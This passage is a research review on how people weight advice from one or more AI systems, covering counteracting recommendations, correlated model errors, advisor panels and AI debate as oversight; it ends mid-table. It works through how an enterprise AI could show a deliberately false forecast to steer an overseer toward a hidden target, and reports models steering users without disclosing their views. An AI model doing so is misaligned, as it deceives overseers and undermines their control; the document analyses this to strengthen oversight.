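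An advisor's agreement with a person is not a reliable sign of accuracy if the advisor shares the person's errors. An advisor who always repeats the participant's answer would agree 100% of the time but be right only 71% of the time. *Psychology of advisor choice* describes a 2021 experiment by Niccolò Pescetelli and Nick Yeung in which two advisors were equally accurate but one agreed with participants more often. When participants received no feedback, the advisor who agreed more often had more influence.

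Someone who oversees AI reviews of unreleased software often lacks feedback, as some of the participants did. A serious flaw may take months to appear, and a single outcome is weak evidence of whether 10% or 70% was the better estimate. If one AI system tends to repeat the overseer's stated views, the overseer could come to prefer it without any evidence that it is more accurate. A record of how each system's past estimates turned out would provide the kind of feedback that led participants to choose the accurate advisor.

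## Forecasts from two AI systems in the City Manager Game

An overseer who sees one AI estimate has to decide how far to move their own estimate towards it. With two estimates, the overseer also has to decide how much weight to give each. Experiments with a single machine estimate give a baseline for judging the effect of adding a second.

### One AI estimate

In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, experts estimated tumour-cell percentages first on their own and then, two weeks later, with an AI prediction. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. In the final estimates, the expert's earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI prediction had a weight of 0.44. The AI prediction's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it.

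These weights probably overstate the AI's influence. The experts examined each image again in the second round, and no group repeated the task without the AI. Even an expert who ignored the AI would have given a somewhat different estimate the second time. That new estimate and the AI prediction would both tend to follow the true percentage, so part of the change would count toward the AI's weight in the regression.

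With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The results were less favourable at the 25% mark, the minimum share of tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing. Experts followed the AI across that mark in 67 of 560 estimates, changing a correct answer to a wrong one in 38 cases and correcting a wrong one in 29. An estimate can get closer to the truth and still end up on the wrong side of a threshold. If the true share is 28%, an expert who moves from 40% to 24% cuts the error from 12 points to 4 but would wrongly reject the sample.

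The experts relied more on good predictions than on poor ones. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its prediction was closer to the truth than the expert's earlier estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Part of this gap may also come from the experts making a second estimate. The AI was more likely to be closer when the expert's first estimate was unusually bad, and estimating again would often have improved such an estimate even without the AI's prediction.

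The experiment in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* shows more directly how people respond to a machine's accuracy. In about a hundred trials, 89 people judged the proportions of blue and orange pixels in a display, usually saw a machine's estimate, and answered again. They then saw the correct answer. The machine's estimates were within 1.5 percentage points of the truth at first, within 10 points for the next 20 trials, and within 1.5 points again afterward.

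The last column of the table gives the weight that would have minimised the squared error. The calculation assumes that people's errors followed a bell curve and were independent of the machine's. Errors are in percentage points.

| Machine's figures | Error of first answer | Machine's error | Error of final answer | Actual weight on machine | Best weight on machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.06 | 0.75 | 1.58 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
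| Less accurate | 2.91 | 5.00 | 2.75 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Accurate again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 1.79 | 0.46 | 0.94 |

People gave the less accurate system about the right weight but relied far too little on the accurate one. In the first phase, they could have halved their final error by copying its forecasts. Their trust recovered only partly after the bad phase, although the system was again as accurate as before.

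An average weight can hide a mixture of copying and ignoring, so the researchers examined each person's answers separately. If a person always moves the same fraction of the way to the machine's figure, plotting the size of the move against the distance to that figure gives a straight line. A straight line fitted better than two curved alternatives for 63 of the 89 people in the first phase and 50 in the last, but for only 36 in both. The researchers did not formally test for a mixture of copying and ignoring. However, such a mixture would make the raw weights cluster at 0 or 1, and they did not, so most people seem to have averaged.

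People can also give a machine much less weight. In *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) studied an eight-month tournament with questions on topics such as the future exchange rate of the South Korean won. They compared forecasters who saw machine forecasts with others who did not, and estimated that people gave the machine a weight of only 0.14. These forecasters could do their own research and, unlike the people judging pixels, did not learn the answer within seconds.

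### Two AI estimates

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) showed people estimates from two AI systems at once. In their City Manager Game, 69 participants made forecasts about city finance and commerce, public health, and parks. One task was to forecast the number of applications to a grant programme from information about earlier programmes. Participants entered an initial forecast, received advice and then made a final forecast, which counted for 75% of the round's score.

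The advice came under three labels. The enterprise AI was presented as the city's own decision-support system, the personal AI as an outside assistant, and the human expert as a professional advisor. The researchers had fixed all the numbers in advance, and no AI system produced forecasts during the game.

In rounds with one advisor, the fitted weight on the advice was 0.65 for the enterprise AI and 0.55 for both the personal AI and the human expert. The 95% confidence intervals were wide, running from 0.42 to 0.79 for the enterprise AI and from 0.36 to 0.70 for the personal AI. In rounds with both AI systems, the fitted equation was:

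final forecast = 0.35 × initial forecast + 0.37 × enterprise AI + 0.28 × personal AI

Suppose a participant first forecasts 560 grant applications, then sees forecasts of 520 from the enterprise AI and 600 from the personal AI. The equation gives a final forecast of 196 + 192 + 168 = 556. The enterprise AI lowers the forecast by about 15 and the personal AI raises it by about 11, so it changes by only 4, even though the two AI systems account for 65% of the final figure.

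The enterprise AI also had a weight of 0.65 when it was the only advisor, so adding the personal AI seems to have reduced the enterprise AI's influence but not the weight on the participant's own forecast. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of round used different tasks. The fitted weights on the three forecasts are not far from a third each. Law students who heard opposing demands in court seem to have divided the weight in much the same way.

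Participants gave the enterprise AI a weight of 0.37 and the personal AI a weight of 0.28, which is weak evidence that they favoured the enterprise AI. The personal AI's weight was about 0.75 times the enterprise AI's, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 1.29, which includes 1, or equal weighting. When Liu and Sinchaisri included five more participants with complete records, the weights changed to 0.35 for the enterprise AI and 0.30 for the personal AI.

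### What the pooled weights leave out

Liu and Sinchaisri fitted a single two-AI equation to all 138 answers because each participant completed only two of the rounds it covered. The equation would have looked much the same if nobody had averaged the forecasts and instead 35% of participants had kept their own, 37% had copied the enterprise AI's and 28% had copied the personal AI's.

The equation also predicted individual answers poorly. Liu and Sinchaisri applied it to later rounds in which participants again saw both AI systems. Its predictions differed from the participants' final forecasts by 30 units on average, more than those forecasts differed from the actual values.

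The weights also depend on how the data are pooled. When the researchers calculated a weight of advice for each participant and averaged the results, the enterprise AI's weight in the single-advisor rounds fell from 0.65, the highest, to 0.38, the lowest. The personal AI's weight was 0.41 and the human expert's was 0.44. None of the differences between these averages was statistically significant.

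The two methods give different results because the pooled equation gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the initial forecast. Suppose someone moves 20% of the way towards advice that is 10 units away, and 70% of the way towards advice that is 100 units away. The plain average of these weights is 0.45. The pooled method counts each round in proportion to the squared distance, so the second round counts 100 times as much as the first and the result is about 0.70. Participants may therefore have relied more on the enterprise AI when its forecast was far from their own, or a few people with large gaps may have followed it closely.

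More answers from each person would help to separate these possibilities. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants estimated the probability that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21, with recommendations from an AI system. This was enough to estimate a separate weight for each participant. The AI's weight was about 0.03 lower for every additional 10 points of confidence participants had in their own estimates, and about 0.03 higher for every additional 10 points of accuracy they attributed to the AI. An individual overseer's weights may therefore differ considerably from a group's.

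The City Manager Game has other limits as a guide to AI oversight. The participants played it for a university course assignment and probably knew little about municipal grants. They all completed the tasks in the same order, so a difference between advisors could come from the tasks or from practice instead of the labels. The researchers wrote the numbers themselves, so the game cannot show how often two real AI systems disagree or make the same error.

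The study also does not show whether participants gave more weight to the AI number they saw first, because the researchers did not compare a group that saw the enterprise AI's number first with one that saw the personal AI's number first. The larger weight on the enterprise AI could reflect its official-sounding label, its place on the screen or chance.

### Cancelling another advisor's error

Liu and Sinchaisri are mainly interested in how an advisor should respond when the person it advises may also consult a personal AI. An advisor can predict a widely available AI system's answer fairly well by asking that system the same question. If the advisor expects the personal AI's number to be too high, it can compensate with a number that is too low, which is called a counteracting recommendation.

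A sole advisor can also adjust its advice to a person's habits. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) describes a simulated person who follows an AI system only if it is at least 10 percentage points more confident than they are. Overstating the AI's confidence can lead this person to better decisions, but not when the AI is close to 50% sure, because being confidently wrong would then do too much harm.

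In the game, the counteracting number was as far from the true outcome as the personal AI's number, but on the opposite side:

enterprise AI's number = 2 × outcome − personal AI's number

If the true number of grant applications is 500 and the personal AI forecasts 600, the enterprise AI forecasts 400. The average of the two forecasts is 500. But participants also used their own initial forecast and may not have given both AI systems equal weight, so some error could remain.

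To find that error, let w₀, w_E and w_P be the weights on the initial forecast, the enterprise AI and the personal AI. They add up to 1, so the error of the final forecast is the weighted sum of the three errors:

final error = w₀ × initial error + w_E × enterprise AI's error + w_P × personal AI's error

Counteraction makes the enterprise AI's error equal to minus the personal AI's error. Substituting this gives:

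final error = w₀ × initial error + (w_P − w_E) × personal AI's error

For the participant who began at 560, the initial error is 60 and the personal AI's error is 100. The final error is 0.35 × 60 − 0.09 × 100 = 21 − 9 = 12. The final forecast was 556 when the enterprise AI gave its unadjusted number, 520, so counteraction reduces the error from 56 to 12.

Counteraction increases the error for a participant who began at 440. Using the unadjusted numbers, this participant would reach about 514, an error of 14, because the AI systems' high forecasts offset the participant's low one. Counteraction removes that benefit and leaves an error of −21 − 9 = −30. Whether counteraction helps therefore depends on the participant's own forecast as well as on the two AI systems.

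An advisor who knew the initial forecast and the weights could remove the error entirely. Setting the final forecast equal to a chosen target and solving for the enterprise AI's number gives:

enterprise AI's number = target + (w₀/w_E) × (target − initial forecast) + (w_P/w_E) × (target − personal AI's number)

If the target is 500, the participant's initial forecast is 560 and the personal AI's forecast is 600, the enterprise AI should show about 368. The game set the counteracting numbers by the simpler rule, which did not use participants' initial forecasts or weights.

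### The test of counteraction

Only one group of rounds allows a fair comparison. In these rounds, each participant saw the personal AI alongside a counteracting number twice and an unadjusted number once. The average final error was 24.9 units with counteraction and 30.3 without it. Calculated from the unrounded averages, the error was 5.5 units lower with counteraction, with a 95% interval from 15.4 lower to 4.5 higher.

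The result is inconclusive because the effect varied so much between participants. Only 37 of the 69 had a lower error with counteraction. One participant's error was 217.5 units lower with counteraction, which accounts for more than half of the average reduction. Without that participant, the average reduction would be about 2.3 units. If the true reduction is 5.5 units and people vary as much as they did here, an experiment would need about 450 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

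Averaging the two AI numbers would have given an error of zero with counteraction and 25.0 without it. Participants missed most of this potential gain, apparently because of their own initial forecasts and the unequal weights they put on the AI systems. When the earlier weights are applied to the counteracting rounds, the initial forecasts contribute an average of about 21 units of error and the unequal weights about 5. These amounts cannot be added to get the total error because the two errors were sometimes in opposite directions.

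The experiment also gave the enterprise AI an advantage no real advisor has, because the researchers calculated its counteracting numbers from the true outcome. A real advisor would have to use its own estimate, so the average of the two AI numbers would always equal that estimate, and the overseer would lose any information the personal AI had added. Suppose both systems are unbiased and typically off by 20 units, with independent errors. The typical error would be about 14 if the overseer averaged their honest numbers, but 20 with counteraction.

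An advisor could avoid this by aiming for the average of its own estimate and the personal AI's, but under the simple counteraction rule it would then report its own honest estimate. So when two AI systems are equally good and the overseer weighs them equally, an advisor that wants an accurate result does best to report what it believes. Counteraction helps only if the advisor knows something about the other system's error that the overseer does not.

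An overseer who never looks at the personal AI's forecast faces a further risk. With the single-advisor weight of 0.65, the participant who began at 560 and saw only the enterprise AI's forecast of 400 would end at about 456, which is 44 units too low. The honest forecast of 520 would have led to 534, which is 34 units too high.

In another part of the game, participants had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's number. They succeeded in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and ten seconds, but in only 20% with a ten-character code and eight seconds. Over ten such rounds, 20 participants never saw the number and three saw it every time.

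In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, a careful advisor counteracts the personal AI less when it is unsure whether the overseer will see that AI's number. With the fitted weights, an advisor who is certain the overseer will see it should move its own number by about 75 units for every 100 units between the personal AI's number and the target. If the chance is 50%, the best move is about 26 units. The final forecast will typically still miss the target by about 16 units, because no single number works both when the overseer sees the personal AI and when they don't.

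### When the advisor's target is not the truth

The target in these formulas doesn't have to be the true value. Liu and Sinchaisri note that it could be an institutional or strategic objective. Suppose a city department wants a larger grant budget and has set up its enterprise AI to steer forecasts towards 600 applications. The participant and the personal AI both correctly forecast the true number, 500. With the fitted weights, the enterprise AI can still bring the final forecast to 600 by showing a forecast of 770.

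A second AI system is therefore a weaker safeguard than it may seem. The overseer in this example consulted an accurate, independent source, but the enterprise AI had already taken that source into account in its own estimate. When an overseer averages two advisors' estimates, one advisor can easily steer the result if it has access to the other's estimate.

The calculation assumes that the overseer gives 770 the same weight as a more moderate number. Research on reversed anchoring suggests that people may discount an extreme number when they see it beside a moderate one, so the tactic could fail or backfire. Participants in the game did not know that the enterprise AI was counteracting, and the experiment tested no target other than the truth.

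Current language models sometimes steer people without telling them. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, had six models each choose a side on 220 contested questions. Users then presented each question as a hypothetical dilemma and mentioned which answer they favoured. When the user leaned against the model's choice, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user agreed with the model. Of these one-sided replies, 85% never disclosed that the model had a view of its own. The questions had no correct answer and the models were not competing with another advisor, so the experiment shows undisclosed steering but not the use of false numbers to cancel out a rival's.

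If the advisor cannot predict the personal AI's number, the user has some protection against steering, because the advisor can only offset the number it expects. The personal AI's number has a weight of 0.28, so if it typically differs from the advisor's expectation by 50 units, the final forecast will typically miss the advisor's target by about 14 units. On average, though, the forecast will still land on the target.

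Keeping a record of each system's errors would be a more direct check. A counteracting number has to be wrong to work, so an overseer who later learns the outcomes can see that the enterprise AI is repeatedly wrong. The people judging pixels reduced the weight they gave the machine's figures from 0.57 to 0.32 when those figures became less accurate. An overseer who reacted the same way would give the enterprise AI less influence, and it would then need more extreme numbers to have the same effect.

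## Panels of three and five AI advisors

When two AI systems give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, the overseer has no majority to follow, but a third answer always creates one. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested whether people judge better with a panel of three or five AI advisors than with one.

### Accuracy by panel size

The 348 participants were online workers, and each did one of three tasks. They read short profiles and predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year in about 1994, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. For each of 50 cases, participants answered, rated their confidence, read the AI advice and answered again. Their first answers were right 64% of the time.

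The advisors were decision trees, simple models that reach a prediction through a series of tests on the profile. Tsuchiya and Baba trained many trees on the same 500 cases and kept those that got exactly 35 of the 50 test cases right. Every advisor was therefore 70% accurate, but they made mistakes on different cases. A language model wrote a short explanation for each prediction. Participants with several advisors read the explanations one after another and had to identify the features each advisor had relied on.

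The comparison of panel sizes used 260 participants, with about 30 in each group. On the income task, average accuracy was 73.7% with three models and 70.6% with one (p = .012), a difference of about one and a half cases in 50. On the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three and 64% with one (p = .002). Panel size made no significant difference to predictions of reoffending. Five models were not significantly better than one on any task, although the dating result came close (p = .064). These results don't establish that five advisors are worse than three, because the groups were so small.

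If the models had made independent errors, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. Trees trained on the same cases probably share some errors, so the real majorities were probably less accurate. The participants may therefore have fallen short partly because of the advice and partly because of how they used it.

### Unanimous and split panels

Tsuchiya and Baba also compared unanimous advice from the three models with two-to-one splits. The table covers only cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the majority's. There were only two possible answers, so either the participant or the majority was right.

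| Task | Adopted correct advice, unanimous | Adopted correct advice, split | Kept own correct answer, unanimous | Kept own correct answer, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

On the income task, participants almost always accepted a unanimous panel's help when they were wrong. But when they were right and the panel was wrong, they gave up their correct answer 79% of the time. This is overreliance, though it may still be a good trade. Let q be the chance that the panel is right when it disagrees with the participant:

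share of final answers right = q × share adopting correct advice + (1 − q) × share keeping a correct answer

If q is 80%, the income participants' response to unanimous panels would make them right in about 76% of disagreements, and their response to split panels would make them right in about 49%. If q is 40%, the figures would be 49% and 54%. The response to unanimous panels, which is more deferential, does better whenever q is above about 47%.

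Unanimity seems to have made participants more willing to follow the panel without making them much better at telling good advice from bad. On the income task, they switched to a unanimous panel's advice 90% of the time when it was right and 79% when it was wrong. For split panels, the rates were 46% and 40%. On the other two tasks, they switched to unanimous advice at least as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

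Whether deferring to a unanimous panel is worthwhile depends on what the oversight is for. Suppose three AI reviewers all pass a program in which the overseer has correctly spotted a serious flaw. At the income task's rates, the overseer would stick to that judgment about one time in five. Even if deference raises the overall share of correct decisions, this is a serious problem when the overseer's main job is to catch what the AI systems miss. It is worse still when missing a flaw does more damage than delaying a sound release.

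On the income task, participants switched to the panel's answer in 84% of their disagreements with unanimous panels, but their accuracy on those cases did not improve significantly. The panels must have been wrong in many of those disagreements, or so much switching would have clearly improved accuracy. Unanimous advice did improve accuracy on the other two tasks, and advice from split panels improved it on all three.

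In these comparisons, the researchers did not randomly assign panels to agree or split. Models agree more often on some kinds of profile than on others, so the profiles may account for part of the difference between unanimous and split panels.

### Near-even splits among five models

A five-model panel can split four to one or three to two. If the models are equally accurate and make independent errors, the strength of the evidence for the majority's answer depends only on the size of its lead. When each model is 70% accurate, each vote for an answer multiplies its odds by 7/3, and each vote against divides them by 7/3. A three-to-two majority therefore multiplies the odds by 7/3, the same as a single model.

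The next table arranges Tsuchiya and Baba's results by that lead and shows how often participants who disagreed with the majority switched to its answer.

| Panel | Lead | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Two to one | 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Three to two | 1 | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| Three to none | 3 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Four to one | 3 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
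| Five to none | 5 | 88% | 67% | 65% |

On every task, participants followed a majority with the same lead less often when the panel was larger and more divided. They seem to have responded to dissent, or to the majority's share of the panel, as well as to its lead. This pattern is only suggestive, because the rows come from different people and cases and the researchers did not test it.

When the five models split three to two, participants were no more accurate after the advice than before it on any task. Their confidence also fell significantly on the reoffending task and on the income task, where it dropped from 3.79 to 3.17 on a scale from 0 to 6. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion from too many conflicting opinions, and suggest that this confusion explains why five models brought no clear gain.

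Some of that caution was sensible. When someone who is right 64% of the time disagrees with an independent model that is right 70% of the time, they should expect the model to be right in only about 57% of cases. A three-to-two majority of such models is no more likely to be right. A four-to-one majority of independent models would be right in about 88% of such disagreements, so participants who switched only 38% of the time on the reoffending task would have rejected good advice. How much good advice they actually rejected depends on how many errors the models shared.

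### Evidence or social pressure

People may follow a majority because they think it is probably right, which psychologists call informational conformity, or because they want to fit in, called normative conformity. Tsuchiya and Baba found some signs of both. One participant wrote that repeated similar opinions "felt pressuring", and another described changing an answer after thinking in terms of a majority vote.

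The first study found little evidence of strong social pressure. Average ratings of felt pressure were below 1.6 out of 6 in every group. Switching correlated significantly with felt pressure in one of nine groups and with the AI's perceived intelligence in two, for a total of three significant correlations out of 18, where chance alone would produce about one. In a second study, another 88 participants saw three models with human faces, names and a conversational tone. These features had no detectable effect on accuracy or on how often people followed the advice.

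Pressure to agree may matter more when a question has no correct answer. Song, Tan and colleagues (*Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, 2024) had 94 people discuss social issues with one, three or five AI agents that shared a position. Several agents shifted participants' opinions more than a single agent did, and participants felt more pressure to agree. Five agents had no more effect than three and drove some participants further from the agents' position.

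Besides the number of advisors, the reasons they give can influence people. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on moral dilemmas with 165 people. One supposed AI system that gave reasons influenced answers about as much as a unanimous group of six people, while a system that gave only brief answers had less influence. Every model in Tsuchiya and Baba's panels came with an explanation, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of more votes from the effect of more arguments.

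### Second opinions

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) studied a situation closer to that of an overseer with two AI reviewers. In its first experiment, 428 people decided whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI model that was correct on 15 of them. Some participants also saw the judgments of another person, who had agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews.

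Participants who saw a second opinion followed the AI less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right. Their accuracy did not change significantly. They took longer to decide and were more confident in their correct decisions. The drop in following wrong advice was largest when the second opinion disagreed with the AI most often.

Frequent disagreement could not have helped much here. On a yes-or-no question, someone who disagrees with the AI is right only when the AI is wrong, and the AI was wrong on 25% of the reviews. People who agreed with it on 30% of the reviews could therefore have been right on at most 55%, and most of their disagreements were with correct advice.

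In a second experiment with 516 people, the results were similar whether the researchers described the second opinion as coming from a person or from another AI model, so its content seems to have mattered more than its label. In a third experiment, with 336 people, some participants could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once followed wrong advice less often without rejecting correct advice more often, but only when the second opinions agreed with the AI fairly often. Because these participants had chosen to ask, they may have differed from the comparison group in other ways.

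### Agreement that does not predict accuracy

Agreement between advisors is usually at least weak evidence that they are right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment in which it was not. They asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Everyone saw an AI model's overall verdict, and half also saw two separate verdicts from the same model, one based on the photographs and one on the technical specifications. The researchers selected the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two separate verdicts agreed.

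When the separate verdicts agreed, showing them raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them barely changed either rate. The rate of following correct advice rose from 68.8% to 69.4%, and the rate of rejecting wrong advice rose from 46.2% to 46.7%.

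Accuracy on the cars with matching verdicts still rose by about 3.8 percentage points, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong (0.75 × 9.2 − 0.25 × 12.5). The same change in behaviour would have lowered accuracy if the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time. Across all cars, the effect on accuracy was not significant (p = .074).

Nobody told the participants that agreement was uninformative, and they received no feedback from which to learn it, so calling them irrational would be too harsh. The experiment shows that agreement reassures people even when it shouldn't, which matters most when the verdicts share a source, as these two did.

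Disagreement had less effect here than in the panel experiment, where people followed split majorities less often. This may be because people could still use the overall verdict to choose a side. An overseer who receives two conflicting reports and an AI-written conclusion might likewise pay little attention to the conflict, though the experiment did not test this.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

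*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared mistakes by counting how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It used two large sets of multiple-choice results. In the first, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. In the second, with 349 models and usually more options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random guesses. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

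Random guessing is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But the overlap still makes it less reliable to have one model check another. When Kim and colleagues graded models against a single model's answers, the grades tended to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because shared mistakes counted as correct.

Raw agreement is a misleading measure because accurate models agree on the right answers. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

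similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 0 on this measure means the models agree no more than independent models would. The measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option. By this measure, models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

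On yes-or-no questions, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer, so researchers measure whether models fail on the same questions. They can then use the formula for correlated errors to convert the correlation into an equivalent number of independent advisors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions about how two sentences relate to each other. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes, compared with about 2.0 for five models.

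When all nine models gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, compared with an expected less than one if their errors were independent. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. The nine models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of these questions, barely more than the best single model (71.8%). On a second set of questions, the best single model did clearly better than the models' majority vote (84.2% against 77.7%).

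Newer models from competing companies still make many of the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time on the main test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

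Weaker models shared few errors with the leading ones. Adding five of them to a panel of six leading models made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9, and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of just the three leading models from different companies was still more accurate, at 93.3%. An overseer who adds a weak advisor for its independence may therefore lose more accuracy from its mistakes than they gain from its independence.

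Agreement between repeated runs of one model is no better a guarantee. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions and found that a model's agreement with itself was only a weak sign of correctness. GPT-4.1, an older model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on about three quarters of the science questions, and that answer was wrong on 48% of them.

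Models can also agree with one another more than they agree with people. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed students' difficulties in 100 items from mathematics tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.76 to 0.78, while their agreement with the human consensus ranged from 0.52 to 0.60.

A calculation shows how shared errors affect unanimity. It assumes three models that are each right 70% of the time. With probability c they all give one shared answer, and otherwise they answer independently, so the correlation between their errors is c. The last column assumes an overseer who is right 64% of the time and whose errors are independent of the models'.

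| Error correlation | Panel is unanimous | Unanimous panel is right | Unanimous panel is right when the overseer disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 93% | 88% |
| 0.39 | 62% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.56 | 72% | 75% | 63% |
| 1 | 100% | 70% | 57% |

Shared errors make unanimity more common and less informative. With a correlation of 0.56, a unanimous panel is only five percentage points more likely to be right than a single model. The percentages are only illustrative, because the two middle correlations come from Kohli and from Hossain and colleagues, who tested other tasks, and Hossain and colleagues' three models were far more than 70% accurate. Even so, an overseer who disagrees with three similar AI systems has much more reason to investigate than the three-to-one count suggests.

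### What yes-or-no answers leave out

An odd number of yes-or-no answers always has a majority, but a set of numerical estimates may not. Suppose three reviewers put the chance of a serious flaw at 45%, 48% and 95%, and the company blocks a release at 50% or more. A majority vote would allow the release, as would the median of 48%, but the average of about 63% would block it. The panel experiment shows that people respond to majorities, but it does not show which of these figures they would enter.

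Yes-or-no answers also have no distance between them. A dissenting estimate can be slightly or very different from the others, and people discount distant estimates more, but a dissenting yes-or-no answer can only be the opposite one. Participants cannot compromise between yes and no, so when 84% of them switch to a unanimous panel's answer, it does not follow that they would move 84% of the way towards its number. Averaging yes-or-no answers cannot benefit from bracketing as averaging estimates can, because there is no value between yes and no for the average to reach.

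Participants' confidence ratings show some shifts that their answers do not. With three models on the income task, confidence rose from 3.90 to 4.41 after unanimous advice and fell from 3.47 to 3.26 after split advice. Mishra and colleagues likewise point out that asking people for a price could show changes that a choice between "reasonable" and "overpriced" misses. Tsuchiya and Baba also counted votes without comparing the order in which participants read them, so their analysis cannot show whether the first advisor had more influence than the last.

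There is also evidence of shared mistakes in numerical estimates. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate how well job applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared their ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65. At that level, three AI estimates provide about as much information as 1.3 independent ones, and five provide about as much as 1.4. Some of the correlation may reflect quirks in the human ratings, which the researchers treated as correct. But if AI reviewers of software share errors to a similar extent, estimates of 28%, 30% and 32% would give an overseer little more evidence than one of them alone.

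## Human judges of debates between AI systems

When AI systems make the same mistakes, an overseer may read several reports that all miss the same flaw. In a debate, two AI systems have to argue for opposing answers, so the overseer hears a case for each. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. Papers on debate call the overseer the judge.

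The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose one AI system argues that a long program is safe, and the overseer has no time to read it all. An opposing system that has found a flaw only has to point to the faulty lines, which the overseer can then check. If the assumption holds, developers could also train AI systems to be truthful by rewarding them for winning debates.

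Debaters, like opposing lawyers, disagree because they are assigned opposing sides, so the judge can learn only from their arguments, not from the fact that they disagree.

### How debate and consultancy work

In a typical experiment, the judge reads a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and says which seems more likely. Each debater then writes an opening argument for its assigned answer. In later rounds the debaters criticise each other's arguments and defend their own, and in some versions the judge can ask questions. At the end, the judge chooses an answer and says how confident they are in it.

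Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system, the consultant, argues for one assigned answer and the judge questions it. The consultant argues equally hard whether its answer is right or wrong, and it is assigned the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right 50% of the time. This is a deliberately harsh comparison, since most real AI advisors are right more than half the time.

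In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues tested both procedures with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had verified. With human debaters, many of them from a university debating team, judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy. With GPT-4 debaters, the figures were 78% and 80%, so debate had no advantage. GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence than people did, and it was poor at defending wrong answers, which made consultancy easier to judge.

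A year later, AI debaters did better on the same kind of question. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had a model write 16 versions of each argument and used the one another model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. Letting judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy.

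### A debate without a hidden text

In those experiments, the debaters' main advantage was a text that the judge could not read. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, removed that advantage and relied instead on the AI system's wider knowledge. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. Each pair had one true statement and one false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements over three rounds, in at most 100 words per turn.

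The experiments involved 507 people, who were not specialists in these subjects and were told not to look anything up. Each person chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then read one debate or questioned one consultant, and then answered again. The table shows the results for the main debate group and the consultancy group, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

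| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 92 | 80 |
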